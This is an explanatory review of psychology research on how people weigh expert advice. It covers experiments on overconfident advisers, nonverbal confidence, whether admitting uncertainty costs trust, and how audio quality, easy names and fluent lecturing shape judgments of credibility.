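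In one sense these participants behaved reasonably. If an adviser has better information and honestly says she is 95% sure, it makes sense to adopt her estimate, and to move less toward the estimate of someone who is 30% sure. This policy led to over-trust because half of the confident advisers were always wrong, and participants had no way to tell which ones.

Only 44% of the participants who had to pay for feedback on their adviser bought it even once, and the group accepted 22% of all offers. They checked confident advisers less, buying feedback an average of 0.63 times out of five offers for a confident adviser and 1.58 times for an unconfident one. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on how often they checked, so they checked an overconfident adviser who was always wrong no more often than a confident one who was always right.

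Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unconfident ones. Among those who bought some, it was 0.67 for confident advisers and 0.68 for unconfident ones. Seeing feedback may have made people rely less on confidence. But participants chose whether to buy it, so the buyers may have been more sceptical from the start.

The two studies largely reconcile the earlier findings, but they don't explain why the students who judged the stock forecasters preferred the overconfident one despite receiving feedback. Sah and colleagues give several possible reasons. Those students made no predictions of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they may have paid little attention to the results. The forecasters were also equally accurate, and a 15-point gap in confidence is much harder to notice than the 65-point gap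 between the advisers in the weight task. Feedback that would expose extreme overconfidence may therefore fail to expose moderate overconfidence. Even long observation does not always help people correct for it. Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch two advisers over 120 trials, and the participants still failed to adjust properly for one adviser's overconfidence or underconfidence.

### The presumption of calibration

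MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed an explanation that fits most of these results, which they called the presumption of calibration. People first assume that a speaker's confidence is a fair guide to how likely she is to be right, and they drop this assumption when they get evidence about how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Someone who follows the confidence heuristic as a pure shortcut may ignore such evidence. Both accounts predict that people without this evidence will follow the more confident adviser, so the results from the group that received no feedback cannot show which account is correct.

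Participants who could not see results seem to have only partly assumed that a confident adviser was right. They gave the confident, accurate adviser a credibility score of 3.54, whereas participants with free feedback gave her 4.41. If people had fully assumed she was right, proof of it should have raised her score much less. Yet her weight of advice was about the same in both groups, 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it.

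Sah and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect deliberate caution, while people's estimates also reflect influences they are unaware of. They also mention a simpler explanation, that participants had little other information. Someone who has seen only a photograph of a face will guess poorly, so they may do best to adopt the estimate of an adviser who has seen a full-body picture, even if they only half trust her. This may be common outside the laboratory, as when a patient doubts a surgeon's confident recommendation but follows it because no other opinion is available.

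People differ in how much they assume that an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short trick problems, to measure people's tendency to think past an intuitive but wrong answer. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless a forecaster could reasonably be certain. The pattern held for forecasts about investments, products and sports.

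Thoughtful people are not always harder to impress. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a greater need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thinking differs from catching one's own mistakes, so both findings can be correct. The students could also compare two forecasters' results, which may have led those who enjoyed thinking more to notice how often the overconfident adviser came closer.

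Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. A forecaster can even seem more expert after lowering her average confidence, if she varies it more. This is a sensible cue, because someone who can tell easy questions from hard ones should be surer about some than others. But the variation shows knowledge only if the confident predictions come true more often than the rest, and a forecaster could give the same impression by varying her confidence at random.

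### Confidence that people show but do not state

In the witness and weight studies, speakers expressed their confidence in words or numbers, which others could later compare with the facts. People also show confidence through their posture, gestures and voice. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, tested whether this kind of confidence is harder to hold against a speaker. They wanted to explain a 2013 finding by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore that people who acted confident kept their high status in a group even after others learned how poorly they had performed.

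In the main experiment, 444 participants practised guessing emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose one of two candidates as a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score would determine their chances of winning $50. Half the participants read what the candidates said about their practice scores. The confident candidate said he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one said he was probably below average. The other participants watched videos in which the candidates talked about topics such as where they came from. The confident candidate sat with his arms spread over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. After choosing, participants learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

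The researchers repeated the experiment with women as candidates, with a task of guessing ages instead of emotions, and with candidates whom participants questioned in person for a minute. In the in-person version, participants learned that both candidates had scored about average. The table shows the share of participants who chose the confident candidate before and after learning the scores.

| Experiment | Participants | Confidence in words: before, after | Confidence in manner: before, after |
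|---|---|---|---|
| Men as candidates | 444 | 68%, 40% | 69%, 67% |
| Guessing ages | 201 | 59%, 36% | 69%, 66% |
| Women as candidates | 311 | 69%, 38% | 71%, 66% |
| Live conversation | 256 | 60%, 37% | 66%, 65% |

Candidates who had boasted lost their lead every time, while those who had only behaved confidently kept almost all of theirs. Participants took the poor scores into account in both cases. In the main experiment, they rated how much they wanted to work with each candidate on a scale from 1 to 6. The confident candidate's rating fell by 1.59 points when he had boasted and by 1.30 when he had only behaved confidently, which is not a large difference.

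Much of the change in participants' choices came from how they rated the cautious candidate. His rating did not fall when he had predicted a below-average score in words, presumably because he had been right about himself, but it fell by 0.62 points when he had only looked timid. A speaker can therefore earn credit later for stating doubts, but not for merely seeming nervous. The live conversations gave clearer evidence that a confident manner protects people. The confident candidate's rating fell by only 0.41 points there, compared with 0.89 when participants had read his boast.

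Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. If someone says she did better than most people, a low score proves her wrong. If she only sat up straight and spoke firmly, she can say that she never claimed to have done well. In another experiment, with 462 participants, both candidates denied ever having been confident in their ability at the task. On a six-point scale of believability, participants rated the confident candidate 3.63 if he had shown confidence only in his manner and 2.33 if he had stated it.

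A stronger test changed only what participants thought they were watching. They all saw the same silent behaviour, in which one man nodded and tapped briskly at a tablet while another hesitated. Among participants who believed the men were doing the emotion test, 83% chose the confident man at first, but only 47% did after learning that both had done badly. Among those who believed the men were rating products online, the share fell only from 77% to 63%. The confident man lost more support when participants could connect his behaviour to a particular failure, which should not have happened if people simply forgave confident body language.

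The same thing happened with advisers in the last experiment, in which 302 students watched five-second videos of two employees recommending business decisions and later learned that each had been right once and wrong once. The share who considered the confident man better at his job fell from 83% to 45% when students could hear which decision each man was speaking about, and from 73% to 56% when the sound was off. Students who watched without sound still thought the confident man had been surer of his decisions, but they had less reason to hold it against him because they couldn't tell which decision he was speaking about.

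An expert on television may benefit in the same way if she speaks firmly but never says how likely her prediction is. However, the candidates in most of these experiments were strangers on a short video. Co-workers who have watched someone for years may know that he speaks just as firmly when he is guessing, and Tenney and colleagues suggest that such people would recognise overconfidence more easily.

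### Why advisers exaggerate their confidence

If listeners reward confidence and seldom check it, advisers have a reason to exaggerate. The credibility scores from the weight task allow a rough estimate of when this pays. When participants saw the results in Study 1, confidence raised an accurate adviser's score by 0.33 and lowered an inaccurate one's by 0.61. When participants in Study 2 saw no results, it raised the average score by 0.34. Suppose that an adviser is equally likely to be right every time or wrong every time, and that a share *q* of her clients check. Sounding sure then changes her average score by

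0.34 × (1 − *q*) + *q* × (0.5 × 0.33 − 0.5 × 0.61) = 0.34 − 0.48*q*.

An adviser who exaggerates her confidence gains unless more than about 71% of her clients check her advice. When participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, only 35% of those with a confident adviser did so. The estimate combines two different samples and doesn't account for clients who warn one another, but it shows why the threat of exposure may not be enough to keep advisers honest.

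Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather forecasters, because anyone can soon compare their predictions with the weather. They expect it to help political candidates and management consultants more often, because they can make vague predictions with many conditions about the distant future.

Competition makes advisers more overconfident. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In one, several advisers competed for customers, and in another, each adviser was paired with a single customer. Overconfidence helped advisers sell in both, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. Competition had the same effect in a third experiment, where some advisers were better than others. An adviser who admits her doubts may therefore lose customers to a rival who knows no more than she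 does.

*Strategically overconfident (to a fault)* (Van Zant, 2022) attributes advisers' overconfidence to self-promotion. But a speaker can also become overconfident without that motive. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness might hesitantly pick someone out of a line-up and then hear from a police officer that the choice was clearly right. The witness will sound more certain when next asked, and by the trial may sincerely identify an innocent person with high confidence. Jurors who look for signs of dishonesty would find none, and would need to know how sure the witness was at the first line-up.

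## Does admitting uncertainty cost an expert trust?

In most experiments, experts who give a range or a probability lose little or no trust on average, while those who say only that they are unsure tend to lose some. These results suggest that honest experts can often avoid choosing between overstating what they know and losing trust, even if people follow confident advisers when they can't check the advice. People's reactions also depend on whether they already agree with what the expert is telling them.

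### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser who says "I am not sure, but I think the home team will win" is expressing doubt about her own knowledge. She can also say with complete assurance that the team has a 60% chance of winning, which expresses doubt only about the outcome. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested these two kinds of doubt separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a game, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

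Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception: participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

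People make a similar distinction in everyday speech. According to *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, they talk about how "sure" or "confident" they are when they lack knowledge, and about how "likely" something is when the event is still undecided. An adviser who says she is not sure may therefore give the impression that someone else knows better. Giving a probability for tomorrow's game does not give that impression, because nobody knows the result yet.

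People might rate an adviser highly but still ignore her advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people used the advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people first made their own predictions, mostly about basketball, baseball or American football games. They then saw an adviser's best guess, which usually came from a statistical model. In most of the studies, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some participants saw only the best guess, such as that two teams would score 45 points in total, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

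In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more likely to follow advice that came with such an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on how good the advice was, or on whether participants knew the adviser's track record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval helps people judge their own guesses. A fan who had predicted 70 points would see that her guess was outside the model's range, and might give it up more readily than if she had seen only the model's estimate of 45.

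These intervals came from real data, such as past scores and professional betting odds, so they were reasonably accurate. The studies don't show that people would favor an adviser whose range was too wide to be useful. Only two of the 12 studies used a human adviser, and people may expect a statistical model to state its margin of error.

### Ranges and bare admissions

Experts can more safely admit uncertainty about forecasts, because everyone knows that the future is uncertain. People might be less forgiving of uncertainty about present facts, such as the number of unemployed people, which they may expect an official to know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on uncertainty about such facts, four online with 4,249 participants and one on the BBC News website.

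In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The text on unemployment gave an official estimate of 1,484,000. Some participants saw only this figure, and others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty about the estimate and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust in the number and in the writers of the report across all three topics, measured on seven-point scales.

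| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal admission | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source, while the verbal admission lowered both. In the later experiments, neither ranges nor verbal admissions significantly affected trust in the source. Across all four experiments, ranges changed trust in the source by a Cohen's *d* of −0.03, which is practically nothing, and verbal admissions changed it by −0.21, which is small. Trust in the number fell by 0.15 with a range and by 0.55 with a verbal admission.

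Lower trust in an uncertain number can be appropriate, since people should rely less on a figure that may be wrong. But a verbal admission without a range probably misled participants about the size of the possible error. The range for unemployment extended less than 5% on either side of the estimate, but a reader told only that the figure could be "somewhat" different might have imagined a much larger error. Participants did consider the numbers more uncertain after a verbal admission than after a range.

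More worryingly, people paid little attention to the amount of uncertainty. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". This had no significant effect on how uncertain participants thought the number was, and only small effects on trust. If people react to a range without considering its width, the range cannot help them tell a precise source from an imprecise one. The researchers suggest that participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide, which would be less of a problem for someone who follows unemployment figures every month.

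In the BBC experiment in October 2019, 1,531 readers of a real news story saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much. However, the range was narrow and the subject was fairly uncontroversial.

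Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, used a more alarming subject and a much wider range. Between March and May 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also saw a range from 10% to 34%, the top of which was twice the estimate. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who had produced the number. Saying that the number was uncertain, without giving a range, lowered that trust by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, which the researchers could detect only by combining all the countries.

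In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the United Kingdom estimates of daily deaths from COVID-19, either for the past week or for the week ahead. Neither giving a range nor simply saying the figure was uncertain affected trust in the source, for either period. No form of uncertainty increased trust in either study. But Kerr and colleagues also mention an experiment during the pandemic in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of deaths as a range instead of a single number.

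### The pooled evidence

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies that compared sources who mentioned uncertainty with sources who did not. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and the effect was not significant in 23 of the 28 studies. This is good evidence that admitting uncertainty does not generally ruin an expert's reputation. People may still react to it, though, because gains and losses in trust could cancel out in the average.

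Opposite effects may cancel out even within one person's judgment. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that an expert who admits uncertainty may seem more honest but less competent. It describes a study in which 66% of participants thought a source was more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers. A single question about trust would not reveal both effects.

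The kind of uncertainty also makes a difference, though a very small one. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and distinguished gaps in scientific knowledge, imprecise methods or measurements, and disagreement among experts. Admitting gaps in knowledge made the message or its source slightly more credible (*d* = 0.09). Imprecision and disagreement had no significant effect on credibility, but made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.15 and −0.12). An expert who reports a wide margin of error for a new technology may therefore keep her credibility while her audience becomes a little less keen on the technology.

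### Problems with the comparison texts

To measure the effect of admitting uncertainty, researchers need a comparison text that differs only in expressing no uncertainty, and many studies lacked one. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a magazine article about the meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues, reports that the comparison text expressed some uncertainty in 18 of the 28 studies, with words such as "about" or "maybe". In nine studies, the texts also differed in other ways, such as complexity.

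If the comparison text also expresses uncertainty, the two versions are more alike, which could hide a real loss of trust. In the studies by van der Bles and colleagues and by Kerr and colleagues, participants who saw no range still read "an estimated 1,484,000" or "about 17%". This probably made little difference here, because van der Bles and colleagues found in a later experiment that adding "estimated" did not make a number seem more uncertain. The meta-analysis also found no overall effect in the seven studies without major faults, although seven studies could easily miss a small effect.

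A more serious problem is that some comparison texts claimed certainty, while others merely left uncertainty out. Suppose researchers test how people react to "This drug probably prevents migraines, but the evidence is limited." If they compare it with "This drug prevents migraines", they measure the effect of mentioning uncertainty. If they compare it with "It is certain that this drug prevents migraines", they also measure how people react to the claim of certainty.

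In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich (*Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, 2024) found that people often trusted a statement less when the speaker called it certain than when the speaker simply made it. In one study, Alfred said that the distance to a city was 50 miles, and Bruno said he was certain that the distance to another city was 50 miles. Of the participants who compared these two statements, 58% thought Alfred was more confident. People seldom say they are certain of something obvious, so saying it may suggest that the matter is open to dispute or that the speaker is relying on their own judgment.

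An expert who admits uncertainty may therefore seem more trustworthy than one who claims certainty partly because the claim itself lowered trust in the other expert. The same experiments show that expressing confidence differs from announcing it. People found "I am certain" less credible than "it is certain", and they thought climate scientists agreed more about a prediction when it was stated without any claim of certainty.

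### Whether people already agree

In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found a reason why the average effect might be close to zero. They predicted that communicating uncertainty would lower trust when the evidence fits what a person already believes, and raise it when the evidence does not.

In their first study, 601 Americans rated how safe they thought the COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute reporting that the vaccines either were or were not linked to a form of facial paralysis. Half of the statements added that the finding was uncertain and gave a reason, such as missing data. The second study used the same design with 1,001 Americans and evidence about whether hurricanes had become more frequent since 1900. Because each study presented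 both findings, believers and sceptics alike could receive evidence they agreed with or doubted.

Both studies supported the prediction. When the institute did not mention uncertainty, people trusted it much more if its evidence fitted their beliefs. When it did mention uncertainty, this relationship was weaker in the vaccine study and almost disappeared in the hurricane study. For hurricanes, the results imply that mentioning uncertainty changed trust in the institute by about

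0.12 − 0.41*c* standard deviations,

where *c* is how well the evidence fitted the person's beliefs, in standard deviations above the average. For someone with *c* = 1, trust fell by 0.29. For someone with *c* = −1, it rose by 0.53. An experiment with equal numbers of both would find an average gain of only 0.12, although most participants had reacted more strongly than that in one direction or the other.

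The researchers think that uncertainty changes how far the evidence seems to agree with a person's beliefs. A sceptic may see a tentative finding as less of a contradiction, while a believer may see it as weaker support. Participants' ratings in the hurricane study fitted this explanation. The reaction may be rational. If a stranger confidently tells you something you have good reason to doubt, it makes sense to doubt her too, but less so if she admits she could be wrong.

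In the vaccine study, the pattern appeared only when the institute reported no link. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no sign that reactions to uncertainty in migration figures depended on people's attitudes to immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest this was because the figures themselves were not controversial enough, even though immigration was. Their own samples contained unusually many people with strong views, so the effects would probably be smaller in the general population. Admitting uncertainty had little effect on what participants believed afterwards, so sceptics who trusted the institute more did not necessarily accept its findings.

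### Why confident advisers still win

These results seem to conflict with those of Sah, Moore and MacCoun, who found that participants who could not check the advice relied much more on confident advisers. But that experiment compared advisers who were 95% sure with advisers who were 30% sure. Most of the experiments on uncertain statistics compared an expert who mentioned uncertainty with one who did not, and an expert who simply gives a figure is not claiming to be 95% sure of it.

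The effect of admitting uncertainty also depends on whether the answer can be known. A better-informed adviser could know a person's weight, so an adviser who is only 30% sure of it reveals that she knows little, but a forecaster who gives a 75% interval for a football score may know as much as anyone can. People therefore seem to penalise signs of ignorance more than uncertainty itself.

In Price and Stone's study, students chose between two financial advisers who both gave probabilities, and they preferred the overconfident one. A forecaster who gives honest probabilities might therefore lose clients to a rival whose probabilities are more extreme, even if giving a probability instead of claiming certainty does no harm in itself.

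Admitting uncertainty has a clearer advantage when the evidence later changes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* summarises a randomised trial of COVID-19 vaccine announcements by Batteux and colleagues, published as *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. According to the summary, trust in a government representative generally fell after people learned that a vaccine worked less well than announced, but it fell less among those who had first received an uncertain announcement. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, also found that mentioning uncertainty protected trust. In their experiment, 800 people read a health authority's statement that a vaccine did not cause heart inflammation, and the finding later changed. This protection only helps experts whose mistakes come to light, so it encourages honesty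 least when people can't easily check what they are told.

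## Why does smooth delivery pass for knowledge?

People tend to think better of a source who is easy to hear and follow, even when the ease comes only from a good microphone. In most experiments that degraded only the sound or picture, poor quality lowered ratings by 0.2 to 0.55 standard deviations, although a recent replication found no significant effect. Students also consider a smooth lecturer more knowledgeable than a halting one who covers the same material, but they usually learn about as much from either.

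### How ease could turn into trust

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to perceive or understand. In the review *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz (2021) describes many things that affect it, including print contrast, a speaker's accent, the complexity of the message and whether the reader is tired. These all produce much the same feeling, so a reader who struggles with a page may not know whether the argument is muddled or the light is poor.

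According to Schwarz, people notice the feeling of ease more than its cause, so they usually attribute it to whatever they are judging. They then interpret it using everyday beliefs about what makes things easy. One such belief is that familiar things are easier to recognise and understand. A speaker who is easy to follow may therefore seem familiar, and people tend to trust what is familiar. Ease is also mildly pleasant. When researchers made drawings of common objects easier to recognise, they recorded more activity in the muscles used for smiling.

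People's everyday beliefs about why something is hard to follow are mostly correct, so processing fluency can be a valid cue. A convoluted argument is harder to follow than a logical one, and a claim that contradicts what the listener already knows takes more effort to absorb. But listeners sometimes blame the argument or the speaker for difficulty caused by something unrelated, such as a bad telephone line, an error psychologists call misattribution.

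If misattribution explains the effect, the effect should shrink when people realise where the difficulty comes from. Schwarz cites an experiment in which a hard-to-read font stopped influencing people's choices once they realised the font was causing the difficulty. The effect should also be larger when the same person gets an easy message and a hard one, one after the other, because people notice changes more than steady conditions.

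### Scientists, witnesses and job applicants on a bad line

Sound quality is a good way to test this because researchers can change it without changing what the speaker says. Newman and Schwarz, in *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), used recordings of real scientists. USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018) describes their first experiment, in which 97 people watched short extracts from two conference talks, one with good sound and one with poor sound. Poor sound lowered their opinion of the talk, the speaker's intelligence and likeability, and the importance of the research. Another 99 people reacted similarly to radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist.

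Listeners in these experiments might have trusted the scientists less because they missed part of what was said. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021) examined this possibility in three experiments with 593 participants. In the first, participants imagined they were jurors and heard two boys describe a visit to the doctor and a trip to the cinema. One recording was clear and the other had an echo. Among the 157 people who could say what both recordings were about, the clear witness scored 4.07 out of 5 for credibility, reliability and trustworthiness, and the witness with the echo scored 3.72.

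In the second experiment, participants remembered less of the echoing testimony. They recognised 66% of the true statements about it, compared with 72% for the clear testimony, and wrongly accepted 38% of the false ones, compared with 32%. The loss was large among people who heard the echo in the first recording, before they knew there would be a memory test, but small among those who heard it in the second, when they expected one. People could apparently make out the words if they tried, and Bild and colleagues suggest they paid less attention to a witness who seemed less credible.

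In the third experiment, participants read a summary of a case in which a parent's car had hit a child outside a school, and estimated the driver's guilt. They then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness disagree about how far away the car had been when the child ran out. The researchers analysed only the 118 participants, out of 205, who correctly reported both distances. These participants rated the clear witness 3.60 and the echoing one 3.18, and their estimates of guilt moved in line with the clear witness, mostly when the clear witness was for the defence. They therefore gave less weight to the echoing witness's evidence even though they had understood its central fact. However, they may have missed other details, and they were probably more attentive than the other 42%.

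A study of job interviews found a similar result. Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018), in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, showed 97 people four simulated Skype interviews for a legal secretary job. Two of the four had background static and a picture that sometimes froze, but viewers could still hear every word. On a ten-point scale, viewers rated candidates' hirability at 6.91 when the connection was good and 6.31 when it was poor.

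The largest test is Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl's *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment* (2025). More than 5,100 people each heard one short recording, either clear or tinny, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. The speaker posed as a job applicant, a possible romantic partner or someone describing a car accident. Listeners rated the tinny voices as less hirable, desirable, credible and intelligent, even when a computer had generated the voice. The researchers had some listeners transcribe the recording to check that they had understood it.

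But *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) found no significant effect of sound quality when another 248 people heard the job application. After exclusions, the average rating was 68.4 out of 100 for the clear recordings and 66.5 for the distorted ones. The table compares the results.

| Experiment | What people judged | Participants | Advantage of good quality (Cohen's *d*) |
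|---|---|---|---|
| Bild and colleagues | Child witnesses | 157 | 0.32 |
| Bild and colleagues | Adult witnesses | 118 | 0.55 |
| Fiechter and colleagues | Hirability on video | 97 | 0.42 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues | Hirability, human voice | 600 | 0.35 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues | Hirability, computer voice | 1,200 | 0.43 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues | Intelligence, computer voice | 1,200 | 0.20 |
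| Barnstone | Hirability, both voices | 217 | 0.14 |
| Barnstone | Intelligence, both voices | 217 | 0.07 |

An effect of 0.35 means that, about 60% of the time, a listener who hears the clear recording will give a higher rating than one who hears the tinny recording. Most of these effects are smaller than the 0.53 effect of a relevant degree in the conjoint experiment by Güngör and colleagues, but a microphone, unlike a degree, is not evidence of knowledge.

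The replication doesn't rule out the effect. Its margin of error for hirability runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, which includes both zero and the 0.35 that Walter-Terrill and colleagues found for the human voice. Barnstone suggests that people may have become used to poor sound on video calls since the original team registered its experiments in 2021. That would fit with misattribution, because someone who has sat through hundreds of such calls should find it easier to blame the microphone.

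### Does it help to know the cause?

Fiechter and colleagues repeated their experiment with 96 new participants, this time adding a warning. Before the first interview, participants read that video and sound quality can affect how people assess job candidates, and that they should try not to let it bias them. The warning made no apparent difference. Candidates with a good connection scored 6.91 and those with a poor one scored 6.35, an effect size of 0.47.

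This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the theory, because Schwarz expects ease to influence people most when its cause is subtle, and a frozen picture is an obvious fault even without a warning. Participants may have known the connection was to blame but corrected too little because they could not tell how far it had lowered their opinion. They also had to press a button whenever one appeared on the screen, which may have distracted them.

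Fiechter and colleagues mention that participants may instead have thought a well-prepared candidate would have tested the connection. In that case, participants understood the cause of the difficulty but held it against the candidate. This cannot easily explain the results for computer-generated voices, which do not need a microphone.

Earlier evidence on warnings is mixed. Fiechter and colleagues cite two studies in which awareness reduced the influence of fluency and two in which it did not. One of the two that found a reduction is Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 work on needlessly long words, in which readers thought less of writers who used them.

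People may rely less on ease when a decision matters to them. Schwarz reviews experiments in which feelings of ease had less influence when the topic was personally important or when participants felt watched. Much of this research concerned how easily people could recall examples, so it may not apply to listening to an expert. But it gives some reason to expect smaller effects in a real courtroom than in an online study. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist quoted by Scientific American, notes that employers weigh many more factors than study participants did.

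### Names that are easy to say

A name that is hard to pronounce doesn't hide any of the message, as poor sound can. Schwarz describes ten experiments in which people considered eBay sellers more trustworthy, and were more willing to buy from them, when their usernames were easy to pronounce. The username had about as large an effect as the seller's reputation rating. In another study, people in New Zealand were more likely to trust someone's answer to a trivia question if the person's name was easy to pronounce. This was true even among names from the same part of the world, so attitudes to particular regions cannot fully explain it.

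The effect of a name may fade as people learn more. On the New York Stock Exchange, newly listed companies with pronounceable ticker symbols, such as KAR, did better at first than those with unpronounceable ones, such as RDO. A $1,000 investment in the pronounceable group would have earned $85.35 more than the same investment in the other group after the first day of trading, but only $20.25 more after a year. Schwarz suggests that investors had better information by then.

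Some of these findings may depend on the names researchers happened to choose. In 2009, Song and Schwarz found that people thought fictitious food additives were more harmful if their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka later obtained the same result with the original names but not with new ones. Some of the new names were misspelled names of existing medicines, and Schwarz points out that these may still have seemed familiar.

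### Lectures that feel instructive

Lecturers are largely responsible for how smoothly they speak, unlike witnesses heard over a bad connection. In a 2013 study by Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney, students watched one of two videos of the same instructor giving the same one-minute explanation. In one, she faced the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, she hunched over a desk, read from notes and stumbled over her words. Students rated the fluent version 4.2 out of 5 and the other 1.5. The two groups' scores on a memory test did not differ significantly, but students who saw the fluent version had expected to remember about twice as much as they did. The others predicted their scores fairly accurately.

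In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) used a 22-minute animated lecture from a real course, because one minute is too short for a dull speaker to lose an audience. They changed only the instructor's voice. In all three experiments, students rated the fluent instructor as more knowledgeable, with effect sizes between 0.61 and 0.75. The table shows students' predicted and actual scores on a multiple-choice test.

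| Time of test | Students | Predicted score: fluent, halting | Actual score: fluent, halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 70 | 62%, 62% | 66%, 65% |
| After 10 minutes | 102 | 44%, 48% | 56%, 62% |
| After one day | 91 | 63%, 57% | 60%, 52% |

Only the difference in actual scores after one day was statistically significant. The fluent lecture's average advantage across the three experiments, weighted by the number of students, was less than one percentage point. The students' predictions did not differ significantly, so they could apparently admire the instructor without assuming they had learned more from her.

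The longer lecture gave students more information to judge by than the instructor's manner alone. In the third experiment, most said they based their predictions on the material or their own ability to learn. Of the 33 who said they relied heavily on the instructor, those who heard the fluent version were clearly overconfident, unlike those who heard the halting version. This group is small, and the researchers did not assign anyone to it, but the same pattern appeared across all the students who heard the fluent version.

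In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (2018), Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues used a 31-minute video that showed the instructor. Students thought they had learned more from the fluent version, but they scored no better on tests given immediately or a day later. Students' estimates of their learning differed between versions here but not in the study that used only a voice, perhaps because a visible speaker draws more attention to her manner.

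Smooth delivery can even influence listeners more than a speaker's stated experience. In *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), students were told before a lecture that the instructor was experienced or inexperienced. This did not significantly affect how much they thought they had learned, whereas fluent delivery raised their estimates without raising their test scores. Fluent delivery also made them more interested in the material and more willing to attend class, so it might help them learn over a whole term.

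The most famous case is a lecture with almost no content. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly introduced a Hollywood actor to an audience of medical educators as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behaviour. He spoke for an hour about game theory, with great enthusiasm and many jokes, contradictions and vague references. More than 90% of the audience found the lecture interesting and well organised, and nobody later reported suspecting a hoax. But as Carpenter and colleagues describe the study, the audience heard only one lecture, so it's unclear how much they were responding to his delivery and how much to his title.

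These lectures are weaker evidence of misattribution than the experiments on sound. The fluent instructors were easy to follow, but they also sounded confident, and earlier experiments have shown that confidence itself persuades people. It is also reasonable to suspect that someone who stumbles through her notes doesn't know the subject well, and that suspicion was wrong here only because the researchers had scripted both versions.

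### When difficulty impresses

Difficulty can make a source seem more skilled, so experts do not always gain trust by making everything as simple as possible. Schwarz describes experiments by Thompson and Ince in which people read about a service in a font that was either easy or hard to read. When the font was hard to read, they thought the task was more demanding, the provider more skilled and the service more valuable. This could work against the provider, because customers who expected great skill were disappointed by an ordinary performance.

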